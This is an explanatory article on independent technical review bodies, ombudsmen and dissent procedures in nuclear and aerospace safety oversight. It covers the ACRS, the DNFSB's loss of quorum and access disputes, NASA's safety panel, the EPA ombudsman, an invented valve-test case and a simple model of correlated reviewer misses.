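# Independent technical review bodies with ombudsman and dissent functions

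## What these bodies do and where they sit

An independent technical review body is a standing group of experts that examines safety decisions from outside the line of command. Such bodies exist in nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight, oil and medicines. Some advise a regulator, the public authority that licenses a hazardous activity. Others advise an operator, the organisation that builds or runs the hazardous system (in artificial intelligence, the developer). Technical review often operates alongside an ombudsman, who impartially investigates complaints, and a dissent procedure, which lets a qualified employee formally disagree with a technical decision.

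### Who decides that a reactor is safe

The ordinary layers of safety oversight are easiest to see in nuclear power. The International Nuclear Safety Group, an expert panel that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), described them in *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems* (2017). The operator has primary responsibility for safety. Its engineers test and maintain the plant, and its managers approve what the engineers propose.

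A separate group inside the same company checks their work. The International Nuclear Safety Group wants these checkers to sit outside the management chain that runs the plant, with their own reporting line to the chief executive and perhaps, in exceptional cases, to the board. It also expects managers to take significant safety questions to a more varied source of advice, such as a company nuclear safety committee with independent members. The Safety Directors Forum, a group of senior nuclear executives in Britain, recommends in *Independent Oversight* (2024) that companies give their checkers authority to "go anywhere, look at anything" and a way to escalate a problem past their own managers. The guidance is voluntary, so each company decides how much of that authority to grant.

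The regulator comes next. It oversees the operator independently and can stop it from running the plant. The outer layers are reviewers from other nuclear companies, international teams under the IAEA, parliaments and the public.

### How the layers fail together

Japan had most of this before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011. It had an advanced industry, an experienced regulator and international peer reviews, including an IAEA review of its regulatory system in 2007. According to the account that the International Nuclear Safety Group adopts, the system failed because people throughout it assumed that the plants could withstand rare and extreme external events. They therefore tended not to challenge the level of safety, and improvements came late.

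Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one cause disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood that knocks out both a pump and its backup. Institutions can fail the same way. If four review groups all believe that no wave can top the sea wall, their four approvals provide little more assurance than one.

Internal checking has a different weakness, because the checker works for the same company as the engineer whose work she checks. Regulators have this problem too, since an agency engineer who thinks the agency is wrong has to say so to the people who decide on promotions. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported on a leaked assessment of safety culture at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in which employees said that managers had passed them over for promotion because they had used the agency's programmes for raising concerns and differing opinions. The survey did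 not test these accounts case by case. But believing that dissent hurts their chances of promotion is enough to keep people quiet, whether or not it is true.

Deadlines can do similar damage without anyone acting in bad faith. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut for maintenance, so the test engineer, her supervisor and the internal checker all work towards the same restart date. So does a regulator who must approve something before the restart.

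A review body can help with all this if it does not share the assumption, the deadline or the employer, but that condition is hard to meet. The International Nuclear Safety Group concedes that outsiders may see peer reviewers as part of the industry, and that reviews may stay partly closed so that reviewers can be candid. The group bases its argument for many independent layers on an analogy with engineering and the lessons of one accident, and does not estimate how many bad decisions an extra layer catches.

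### Three functions

Technical reviewers judge whether a safety decision is sound. They read the safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), question the people who made it, and write down their advice. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards does this for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A review can begin because a decision is due, even if nobody has complained. The advice is rarely binding, but some decision-makers have a duty to respond, meaning they must accept it or reject it in writing with reasons.

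When someone complains that something improper or inadequate has happened, an ombudsman who investigates tries to establish whether the complaint is correct and recommends a remedy, usually without power to order one. A complaint found to be wholly or partly correct is a substantiated concern. The nearest equivalent to an ombudsman in US nuclear regulation is the NRC's allegation programme, though it is not an ombudsman in the strict sense because the people who evaluate complaints work for the regulator. *What is an Allegation*, published by the NRC, defines an allegation as an assertion of "impropriety or inadequacy" in regulated activities that nobody has yet shown to be valid. Workers and members of the public can bring one to the NRC by telephone, email or letter, or by talking to its staff.

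Technical dissent is a qualified person's reasoned disagreement with a technical safety decision, and it need not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. NRC staff can refuse to sign off a draft document by recording a non-concurrence. They can challenge an established agency position by filing a differing professional opinion (DPO). The DPO goes to a panel of knowledgeable employees, and then a senior manager decides and gives reasons (NRC, 2023).

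### Two kinds of ombudsman

"Ombudsman" is a Scandinavian word meaning a representative or proxy. It covers two rather different jobs, and a person with a safety concern needs to know which one their organization's ombudsman does.

The classical ombudsman serves the public. More than 140 states have such institutions, according to the Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019). The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, says the office should be based on statute or, preferably, the constitution, and that the ombudsman should have a legally enforceable right to see documents, enter buildings and get replies from officials within a reasonable time. After investigating, the ombudsman makes recommendations. Much of the pressure to comply comes from publicity, because the ombudsman reports publicly to parliament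 at least once a year and can name authorities that have not complied. Complainants keep their right to go to court.

An organisational ombudsman mainly serves the staff of one company, university or agency. The International Ombuds Association's *Frequently Asked Questions About Ombuds* describes a confidential and informal helper who coaches, mediates and explains the formal options, and who may warn senior leaders about trends without identifying anyone. The ombudsman does not investigate, and a visit does not trigger a formal inquiry. The visitor chooses which option to pursue. Ombuds Blog's *International Ombudsman Institute Adopts Ethical Principles Guide* (2026) compares the association's standards with a new guide for public-sector ombudsmen. Both call for independence and impartiality, but the public-sector guide omits informality because many public-sector ombudsman offices conduct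 formal investigations.

In a 1997 speech that Wagner (2000) discusses in *The Organizational Ombudsman*, Larry Hill reserved the phrase "real ombudsmen" for those who investigate. In his account, a complaint to a public ombudsman sets off a full inquiry, whereas the organisational ombudsman is content to help the individual in the short term. That seems a little harsh, because an off-the-record conversation may be the only one a frightened employee is willing to have. *The Use of Ombuds in Federal Agencies* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2016) found that ombudsmen who serve staff were more likely than those who serve the public to report giving people a safe way to discuss unsafe or illegal behaviour. This finding relies on the ombudsmen's own description of their work, but it suggests that the informal office is useful.

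However, telling a confidential ombudsman about a problem does not put the employer on notice, and the Administrative Conference advises federal ombudsmen to make this clear. The usual exception to confidentiality is an imminent threat of serious harm. Some organisations try to combine the two models. The International Ombuds Association describes hybrid offices that work mostly informally but can also investigate and publish reports.

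Review bodies may need an ombudsman for their own staff. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. After a survey showed that satisfaction among the board's staff was falling, its chairman, Peter Winokur, told Exchange Monitor that he would look into setting up an ombudsman, so that staff could talk to someone management would listen to.

### Neighbouring institutions

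Several other institutions deal with safety decisions or the people who question them. They differ from review bodies in when they act and what they can order.

| Institution | When it acts | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Review body | During design, licensing or operation, often before a decision is final | Usually nothing; it gives advice |
| Accident investigator | After an accident | Usually nothing; it reports causes and recommends changes |
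| Inspector general | After a report of fraud, waste or misconduct in a public agency, or on its own initiative | Usually nothing; it reports its findings to people who can act |
| Court or licensing board | When a party brings a case or an application reaches a hearing | A binding decision, subject to appeal or review |
| Whistleblower law | After an employer retaliates against someone who raised a concern | Remedies for that person, such as reinstatement or back pay |

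According to the International Nuclear Safety Group, the inquiry Japan's parliament set up after the Fukushima accident traced the root causes to culture and institutions. A review body is meant to find such problems before they lead to an accident.

Licensing boards adjudicate applications, unlike review bodies, but the two are easy to confuse because technical experts sit on both. The NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards hold adjudicatory hearings on applications to build and operate plants, and their decisions can become the NRC's final decisions. Each board has three members, drawn from a pool that includes lawyers, physicists and engineers.

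The NRC's *Allegations* limits the agency's complaint programme to complaints about licence holders, applicants, their contractors and vendors, and the employees of any of these. Complaints about the conduct of the NRC's own staff go to its inspector general, who also investigates claims of retaliation, meaning harm to a person's job or career because they raised a concern. Since its *Policy Statement for Nuclear Employees Raising Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation* (1996), the NRC has told employers that it expects workplaces where staff feel free to speak up. Whistleblower law can give an engineer her job back if she lost it for raising a concern, but it does not settle whether she was right about the engineering.

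### A doubt about a valve test

In an invented case under rules like the NRC's, a reactor has a relief valve that must open when the pressure climbs too high. The plant tests the valve with cold water, but in an accident the valve would be exposed to hot steam. An engineer at the plant doubts that passing the test means the valve will open in steam.

She enters the doubt in the corrective action programme, the operator's own system for recording and fixing problems. The NRC would not yet treat it as an allegation, because its definition excludes matters already in that programme unless someone claims that the operator has followed them up badly. This fits the principle that the operator is primarily responsible for safety.

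Her managers close the entry, saying that the test follows the approved procedure, but she still doubts the method. While checking old records, she then notices that one valve's opening pressure matches the previous year's figure to the last decimal place, and she suspects that somebody copied it.

The company's organisational ombudsman can help her decide where to take each of them and can keep her name confidential, but he will not examine the test sheet himself. It is unclear whether the exception for imminent harm covers a valve that matters only in a rare accident. If she tells no one else, the people who could test the valve in steam may never hear of the problem.

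So she telephones the regulator. Her report of the copied figure is a complaint, and the NRC's policy is to protect her identity where it can, to respond immediately if there is an overriding safety issue, and to ask the operator for information where appropriate. Investigators compare the sheets, interview the technicians and decide whether the claim is substantiated. Requesting only the sheet with the copied figure could identify her, because few people will have read it. Requesting several years of valve records would be safer.

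The doubt about cold water goes through a different process. Suppose an engineer at the regulator has independently come to the same view, and his manager wants him to sign a draft letter accepting the test method. His objection is not an allegation either, because the NRC's definition excludes technical questions from its own staff. He can refuse to concur in the draft or, if the agency has already accepted the method, file a DPO. The panel then needs steam data, calculations and a chance to question his reasoning, but it does not need to find anyone at fault.

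A review body could examine the wider question of whether a cold-water test can qualify this valve design at any plant. It could do so without a complaint or dissent, though either might bring the matter to its attention.

If the regulator mixes the two up, it can leave both problems unresolved. An investigator who treats the doubt about the method as a complaint will ask whether anyone broke a rule, find that the technicians followed the approved procedure and close the case as unsubstantiated, even though the valve still has not opened in steam. A technical panel that receives the copied figure as a difference of opinion may argue about whether the valve would have passed, while nobody finds out who copied the number or how many other sheets have the same fault. The file may also reach the panel with the plant engineer's name on it.

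Still, the investigators and the panel need some of each other's work. A panel that relies on past test results needs to know if one of them is suspect, and an investigator needs an engineer to judge how much a missing test matters. The regulator can tell the panel about the test sheet without naming the person who reported it.

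## Who appoints, pays for and can remove the reviewers

If the regulator in the valve case asks a panel to re-examine the cold-water test, the value of that review depends on how much the panel's members have in common with the engineers who accepted the test.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers check a design that contains a flaw, and each misses it with probability q. If one reviewer's miss has no bearing on the other's, both miss it with probability q × q, or q². Reviewers who tend to overlook the same things will both miss it more often. The correlation r measures that tendency. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the reviewers always miss together. The chance that both miss the flaw is

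q² + r·q(1 − q).

The second term is the covariance of the two misses, the amount by which their joint probability exceeds q². Each miss is a yes-or-no event with variance q(1 − q), so the covariance is r times q(1 − q).

If each reviewer misses a flaw with probability q, and their misses have correlation r, then once the first reviewer has missed the flaw, the second misses it with probability q + r(1 − q). When q is 0.2, this probability is 0.2 for independent reviewers (r = 0) but 0.6 when r is 0.5. The probability that both miss the flaw is 0.04 at r = 0, 0.12 at r = 0.5 and 0.20 at r = 1, where the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real review body.

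Shared training raises r because people who learned the same methods overlook the same things. Shared data also raises it, because two reviewers who work from the operator's summary of a test will both miss whatever the summary leaves out. A shared employer raises it as well, because one manager can keep two reviewers quiet as easily as one, and a reviewer who sees a flaw but doesn't report it has in effect missed it.

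Outsiders often know less about the plant, but their independence can be worth some loss of expertise. If an inside reviewer misses a flaw with probability q = 0.2, adding an equally good colleague whose misses correlate with the first reviewer's at r = 0.5 brings the chance that both miss it down to 0.12. Adding an outsider who misses the flaw twice as often, but independently, brings it down to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The outsider's advantage disappears once the correlation between their misses and the inside reviewer's reaches about 0.2. An outsider who knows less and also relies on the operator for data could easily be worse than the colleague.

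### Eight things to check

A reader can look up who appoints the reviewers, who pays them and what they are allowed to see, although nobody can observe r directly.

| Element | What to look for | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A statute that sets out the body's duties | The reviewed organisation abolishing the body or narrowing its work |
| Appointment | Someone outside the reviewed organisation chooses members for their expertise | A panel of sympathetic colleagues |
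| Length of term | Fixed, staggered terms and a rule for late replacements | Reviewers who soften reports to win renewal; empty seats |
| Budget | Money that the reviewed organisation cannot cut | Starving the body after an awkward report |
| Own staff | Engineers whom the body hires and directs | Dependence on the operator's own analysis |
| Right of access | A legal right to documents, sites and people, with deadlines | Reviewing only what the operator chooses to show |
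| Right to publish | The body decides what to release, within narrow secrecy rules | Managers burying the advice |
| Grounds for removal | A short list, such as incapacity or misconduct | Dismissal for an unwelcome finding |

Few bodies score well on all eight. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has a firm legal basis in the Atomic Energy Act, but the NRC, which it advises, controls recruitment and appoints its members for four-year terms. In April 2026, *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) recorded the commission's approval of the committee's request to look for one new member, and the NRC then invited applications until 30 July (NRC, 2026).

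Appointment rules can change quickly. The Hanford Advisory Board gives public advice on the cleanup of a former plutonium site in Washington state. Its members serve as citizens rather than technical reviewers. Local groups used to nominate their own representatives, which helped keep the board independent. Cary reported in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the cleanup, had ended this arrangement on its own authority, and that White House officials would choose 20 members from 25 applicants. The department said the new board would focus more on local people. Hanford Challenge, which campaigns for the site's workers, said the department had got rid of anyone who ever pushed back.

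The Venice Commission's principles for public ombudsmen are a useful standard for terms and removal. They favour a single term of at least seven years, longer than the term of whoever makes the appointment, so that the ombudsman does not have to worry about being reappointed. They allow removal only on grounds listed in law, essentially incapacity or misconduct.

In the United States, such a list may protect a reviewer less than it appears to. Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that Congress cannot stop the president from removing members of the National Labor Relations Board without cause. The Supreme Court had also heard argument on whether to overrule the 1935 precedent that allows Congress to protect members of some independent agencies. The National Labor Relations Board handles labour disputes, but a safety board whose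 members the president appoints could face the same legal challenge.

### NASA's panel resigns

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel by statute after a fire killed three Apollo 1 astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, but NASA's administrator appointed its members.

In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently stepped down as chairman, told a House subcommittee that he had never been so worried about the safety of the space shuttle. He was concerned that NASA was putting off upgrades and reducing long-term safety margins. He had not predicted the failure that destroyed the shuttle Columbia the following February. A piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch, and it broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

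Within days of the accident, the New York Times reported that NASA had earlier removed five of the panel's nine members and two of its consultants. Some of them believed the agency had wanted to suppress their criticism, while NASA said it had wanted to bring in younger people with more current skills. It is very hard for outsiders to tell which account is right. This is a practical argument for fixed, staggered terms, since nobody has to guess why a member left if the term simply ended.

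After the accident, investigators and members of Congress criticised the panel for having too little influence. All nine members resigned in September 2003, saying this would leave NASA free to redesign the panel. Resignation is one of the few sanctions advisers have, but in this case it left NASA without the panel while engineers were preparing the shuttle to fly again. The administrator, Sean O'Keefe, appointed a new panel that November.

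The NASA Authorization Act of 2005 required the panel to report every year to both Congress and the administrator, and to assess whether NASA was carrying out the Columbia investigators' recommendations. Reporting to Congress gave the panel an audience that NASA did not control. But the administrator still appoints the members, so the act did not fix the weakness that the earlier removals had exposed.

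### An ombudsman changes offices

Robert Martin became the US Environmental Protection Agency's national ombudsman for hazardous waste in 1992. He investigated complaints, many from nearby residents, about how the agency handled toxic sites. Congress had authorised the post in 1984, but the authorisation lapsed in 1988 and the agency chose to keep the post. It could therefore reorganise the office without asking Congress.

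The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the arrangement in *EPA's National and Regional Ombudsmen Do Not Have Sufficient Independence* (2001). Martin worked inside the office that ran the waste programmes he investigated, and managers there controlled his budget and staff. The ombudsmen in the agency's regional offices were even less independent, because they also had other duties, sometimes in the same programme that people might complain about.

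Christine Todd Whitman, the agency's administrator, announced in November 2001 that she would move the national ombudsman's work to the agency's inspector general. There was a reasonable case for the move, because the inspector general has a statutory basis, a separate budget and a right to see records, none of which the managers of the waste programmes control. Martin saw the move as an attempt to silence him and went to court. A court order delayed the transfer for some months, but it went ahead in April 2002 and he resigned.

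In July 2002 the GAO told Congress that the transfer might not solve the problem. The inspector general, not the ombudsman, would choose the cases and control the money and staff. The inspector general might also find it harder to audit the ombudsman's work impartially after becoming responsible for it. The transfer put more distance between the ombudsman and the waste managers he would investigate, but his loss of control over cases may matter more to someone with a complaint, because an ombudsman who cannot choose to open a case cannot help much.

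### The reactor committee at its statutory minimum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, on reform of the NRC, on 23 May 2025. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, section 4(b) reduces the committee's personnel and functions to the minimum that its statutory duties require and limits its reviews to issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". The president could not abolish the committee by executive order, because Congress had created it by law.

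The minimum turned out to be fairly low. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes the rule that the NRC published on 17 November 2026 to carry out the order. The law allows up to 15 members and sets no lower limit. The NRC chose a minimum of seven, and the committee had been working with nine over the past year. The rule also makes several changes to the committee's work:

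- The commission no longer has to send it applications to renew reactor licences.
- It stops reviewing the NRC's safety research every three years.
- It loses the power to recommend that the commission start work on a new regulation and to receive a response within 90 days.
- It does not review matters that the NRC considers tangential to a plant's safety, such as emergency preparedness outside the site.

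The commission can still ask for a particular review or study. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December 2026. The NRC used a fast procedure meant for changes it considers uncontroversial.

The first argument for the cuts is speed. The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and each extra review takes up some of that time. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a statement that the rule directs the committee's expertise to "where it matters most" (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, also welcomed the rule. His support deserves some weight because he knows how the committee's members spend their time, although the commission that made the rule also appoints them. Money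 is a minor part of the argument, with the NRC estimating annualised savings of about $390,000 at a 7% discount rate.

The supporters' other argument, about duplication, is a good one. A bill to write similar limits into law would direct the committee towards new, safety-significant issues that it has not already dealt with. House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power* quotes Congresswoman Harshbarger as saying that this would focus the committee's work where it has the greatest value. In the formula, r is close to 1 when the same people review the same design a second time, so they will probably miss what they missed before. If the committee has already approved a reactor design, asking it to examine an identical unit at another site may be a poor use of experts.

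However, under the new rule, the regulator has much of the say over what counts as novel, even though the committee is supposed to check the regulator's judgement. A committee that looks only at novel issues might never have examined the assumption that failed at Fukushima, because it was a familiar one. Such a committee could also miss problems in licence renewals, where the design is familiar but the plant is decades older and its materials may have deteriorated.

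Losing the power to propose regulations is probably the more serious change. A committee that can start a discussion and count on a reply may raise something the regulator has not thought of. The commission's discretion to ask for a study doesn't replace this, because the commission would only ask about problems it already suspects.

The timing also weakens the case for narrowing the committee's remit, because the NRC's own staff may now miss more than they used to. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports above-normal staff departures at the agency. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its most senior and experienced people. This suggests that the NRC could have dropped repeat reviews of approved designs without also taking away the committee's right to raise subjects of its own, though it doesn't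 show that the narrower reviews will let a dangerous design through.

The statutory minimum may change. *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* (Keith, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill, H.R. 9613, in November, and it then went to the Senate. If it becomes law, a later commission might need an act of Congress to restore the wider reviews.

### A safety board with one member

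At US nuclear weapons sites, the Secretary of Energy is both operator and regulator. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by a Department of Energy official, traces the board to 1988, when Congress was worried about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. The board advises the secretary and cannot order the department to do anything.

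The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has strong formal protections, including a statute, its own technical staff and a legal right of access. According to its membership page, the president nominates five respected nuclear safety experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These protections depend on the president making the nominations.

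The board needs a quorum of three members to make formal decisions. The DNFSB's *Press Releases* page lists a loss of quorum in October 2023, before the present administration took office. Patricia Lee's confirmation in July 2024 helped bring the number back to three. The chair, Joyce Connery, then retired in January 2025, leaving two members (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025). The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, finished his second term that October. Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Lee was then the only member, with a term ending in October 2027.

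Summers and Connery left the board without being dismissed. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a law passed for the 2020 fiscal year prevents members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms end. The rule stops a president from avoiding Senate confirmation by keeping old members in place, but it also lets a president empty the board by not nominating replacements. A rule that let members serve until their successors arrived would have kept Summers on the board, but not Connery, who retired. The board tried to fill the gaps by sending the president a list of possible nominees from both parties, according to ANA (2025), a letter from the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a network of campaign groups.

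The law let the board issue formal safety recommendations for about a year without a quorum. After that, The Spokesman-Review reported in October 2025, citing the GAO, the board could offer only nonbinding advice. The year ended in January 2026. The secretary had to answer formal recommendations publicly but did not have to follow them.

Before he left, Summers gave senior officials limited powers, including the power to require reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 40*. The staff kept working, and *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) noted continuing work on the safety of a plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

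The board's access to information weakened next. In her January 2026 report to Congress, Lee (2026) wrote that the secretary's replies were late but that he had not formally refused any information. On 10 March, senior officials at the department issued a memorandum on dealing with the board. The next month, Lee (2026) wrote to the secretary asking him to say how the department would meet the outstanding requests or to refuse them formally, but he did not reply. By July, Lee (2026) had told Congress that the access problems were the most significant in the board's history and had listed eight explicit refusals in six months.

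Officials had stopped the board's staff from joining a regular safety call between weapons sites. They had removed information from reports on the Nevada site and withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety requirements at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. The board also could not review electrical testers at Pantex that help protect nuclear explosives from stray electrical energy.

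According to Lee, the department justified its refusals by saying that some documents were internal or concerned decisions not yet made, and that others covered facilities outside the board's remit. This reasoning would keep a review body away from most decisions until it was too late to influence them, although officials do need somewhere to discuss half-formed ideas and the board's jurisdiction has limits. Withholding the safety reviews for the Pantex exemptions is especially hard to defend, because they are the technical basis for decisions that the board exists to examine. Officials also withdrew some access that the department had promised in a 2022 agreement with the board. Lee's letter gives only the board's side, but it includes dates and quotes several of the refusals.

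The department has also been slow to answer the board's findings. After workers complained about quality checks on components that help keep nuclear explosives safe at Pantex, the board investigated and identified 19 possible safety improvements. The department's response was due on 15 April 2026 but had not arrived when Lee wrote in July.

The public can now see less of the board's work too. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reports that the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports and other technical documents while it worked with the department on how to review them for sensitive information. Some checking is unavoidable because nuclear weapons sites have secrets, but the suspension cuts off much of the board's routine reporting when publicity is one of the few forms of pressure it has left.

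The board had not recovered by late November 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) on 12 November criticised the White House for failing to nominate enough members and the department for continuing to deny the board access. The association campaigns on nuclear weapons and is hardly neutral, but its account fits the board's own letters. Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the access dispute in Nevada on 23 November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*. The board may have no members after Lee's term ends in October 2027 unless the Senate confirms someone before then.

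## How an independent committee reviews a safety decision, and who must answer it

A review body has the most influence while a decision can still change. When a company applies to build a reactor in the United States, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) sees a draft of the NRC staff's safety evaluation. Congress made the committee part of the licensing process after a dispute in which the regulator had kept the committee's advice secret.

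### The reactor near Detroit

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, set up its first committee on reactor hazards in 1947. Edward Teller, the physicist who led it for six years, later called it "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1953 the AEC merged it with a committee on reactor sites to form the ACRS, whose reports were internal.

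*Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, a Columbia University study by Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), describes the dispute that followed. In January 1956 a consortium that included the Detroit Edison Company applied to build a reactor in Michigan that would be cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. The committee told the AEC that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It doubted that the consortium could settle the matter on its own timetable and recommended more experiments.

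One of the AEC's commissioners, Thomas Murray, told the congressional committee that oversaw the agency about this advice, and the committee demanded the report. The AEC argued that the report was part of a decision it had not yet made. The Department of Energy has made much the same argument to the Defense Board. The AEC then offered the committee the report on condition that its members keep it confidential, but they declined. Michigan's governor also asked for the report, and the AEC refused him outright.

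In August the commissioners voted three to one, with Murray against, to let construction begin. The permit required the consortium to resolve the safety concerns before it could operate the reactor. This was defensible, because a reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident. But it is much harder to refuse a company permission to operate a reactor once it has paid to build one.

Congress considered making the committee's reports public. The AEC objected that its experts would become less candid, and an insurance executive, Hubert Yount, worried that public controversy would put people off serving. Congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings because others could read them. The law Congress passed in 1957 made the committee a statutory body but gave it no veto. It required the committee to review every application for a commercial power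 reactor and required publication of its reports, except for classified material.

### From draft to decision

NRC staff begin by checking an application against the regulations and drafting a safety evaluation. During this work, a subcommittee of the ACRS may meet to question the applicant's engineers and the staff. Under the NRC's rules, a subcommittee only gathers information and does preparatory work for the full committee, which must approve any advice. The public can usually watch the meetings.

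The full committee meets about ten times a year. Earlier ACRS bylaws called for scheduling items that needed a report early in the meeting, so the responsible member had time to prepare or revise a draft. In the four fiscal years for which Bowen and colleagues found figures, 54.9% of meetings were fully open to the public and another 38.4% were partly open. The committee closes a session when it needs to discuss commercial secrets or security.

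Staff members tend to work through the regulations one subject at a time, while the committee looks at the plant as a whole. In the invented valve case, a staff reviewer might confirm that the cold-water test follows an approved method. A committee member who had just heard another engineer describe the accident could ask whether the valve would ever be exposed to cold water.

The NRC tells the public at the start of these meetings that members' remarks are individual opinions and that the committee speaks only through its published letters, so members can speak freely. The committee sends its letter to the commission. If the committee recommends any action, the staff reply in writing, explaining what they will change or why they think no change is needed.

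Someone needs to check the agency's reply, because an agency could otherwise satisfy a duty to respond with a polite letter that doesn't address the committee's points. On 16 May 2007 the committee reported on the NRC's long-term plan for safety research, and the agency's executive director for operations answered on 13 June. Nourbakhsh (2007), in *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Report*, then reviewed the answer for the member who led the committee's work on research.

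If the committee and the staff still disagree, the commissioners decide. The staff then finish the safety evaluation, and the commission can issue the licence after an environmental review and any hearings.

The replies show different kinds of influence. When the committee reviewed the licences for two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, the staff explained why they would depart from its advice on handling debris inside the containment building. The applicant revised its documents to address uncertainty in measuring the reactors' power. In its review of the South Texas project, the committee raised a problem with fire analysis that existing guidance did not cover, and the staff agreed to examine it for plants in general.

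### From Piqua to Palisades

The committee's clearest successes date from the 1950s and 1960s. In 1959 it reviewed a reactor planned for Piqua that would use an unfamiliar organic coolant. It said it could not call the project free of undue public hazard without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant agreed to install one. In 1964 its concern that a control rod might shoot out of the core at Connecticut Yankee led to design changes in large water-cooled reactors. In 1966 it observed that the industry had paid too little attention to emergency planning, and this observation eventually led to minimum federal requirements. The NRC's new rule ends its reviews of off-site emergency planning.

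A more recent case is NuScale, which designed a small reactor and applied for certification in 2016. Over four years the committee discussed the design at 40 meetings and wrote 27 reports. It concluded in 2020 that the reactor posed no undue risk, but it listed several unresolved issues, including boron dilution, and asked to review them again. Boron in the cooling water absorbs neutrons and helps to keep the reactor shut down, so if water with too little boron flows into the core, the chain reaction could restart. In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version, with 77 megawatts per module instead of 50. The committee found that the company had changed the design to deal with the issues it had raised, and recommended approval. NuScale was redesigning the reactor anyway and might have made some of these changes unprompted, but the committee had publicly identified the problems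 two years before the new application.

These examples come from people close to the system. Bowen and colleagues interviewed current and former members of the committee, and Meserve once chaired the NRC. For the early history they rely partly on Nourbakhsh, who worked for the committee. These ties are no reason to doubt that Piqua got its containment. But the list of successes comes without a list of hazards the committee missed, so it cannot show how often the committee succeeds.

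The committee's influence is harder to see at Palisades, a Michigan nuclear plant that closed in May 2022 and was meant to stay closed. Its owner, Holtec, then decided to restart it. No American company had restarted a closed nuclear plant before. The main worry was the steam generators. In each one, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. A cracked tube can let radioactive water leak into the clean water.

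While the plant was shut, control of the water chemistry lapsed. Inspectors later found that 1,032 of the 16,438 tubes, about 6%, were degraded. Holtec repaired tubes by fitting metal sleeves inside them. At a public meeting on 3 September 2025, the committee discussed the cracks, and people from Michigan phoned in to object.

ACRS's *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Reauthorization of Power Operations* (2025), sent as a letter on 22 September, endorsed the NRC's process for the restart but warned that conditions peculiar to Palisades might have made the tubes more likely to crack. The committee therefore wanted Holtec to allow for this uncertainty when it calculated how long the plant could run before the next inspection. It also advised NRC inspectors to watch closely for leaks and said it would follow the restart.

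The committee ends its letter by telling the NRC that it does not request a formal response, so NRC's *ACRS 2025 Letter Reports* (2025), the agency's public list of that year's letters, showed no reply to it. The committee may have thought a reply unnecessary because the staff were already going to review Holtec's calculation. If so, it's hard to credit the committee with prompting that review. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2025) records that the agency approved the sleeves on 30 October.

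The argument continued after the letter. Alan Blind, a former director of engineering at Palisades, represented some of the plant's neighbours. In *Comment on Holtec's Use of 95/50 Probability Criteria*, Blind (2025) objected to the statistics behind Holtec's conclusion that the tubes would last for a normal cycle of about 18 months. Holtec had used a 95/50 criterion, meaning a 95% probability of success estimated with 50% confidence. Blind wanted 95/95, which he said was the more usual standard.

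A simple version of the method shows the difference. An engineer measures n randomly chosen items and takes the worst result as the limit. The chance that this limit covers at least 95% of all items is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

It passes 50% when n is 14 and 95% only when n is 59. With 14 measurements, the engineer's limit is about as likely to be too optimistic as not. Holtec's calculation was more elaborate, and a 95/50 criterion can be good enough if the other assumptions are cautious. Whether it was good enough here is a question for specialists, and critics could raise it with the committee. The committee held a further session on Holtec's assessment on 4 December. Blind was expected to speak there, according to *NRC ACRS to Discuss Palisades' Degraded Steam Generators, Dec. 4, 8:30am ET* (2025), a notice from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear.

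### Time and money

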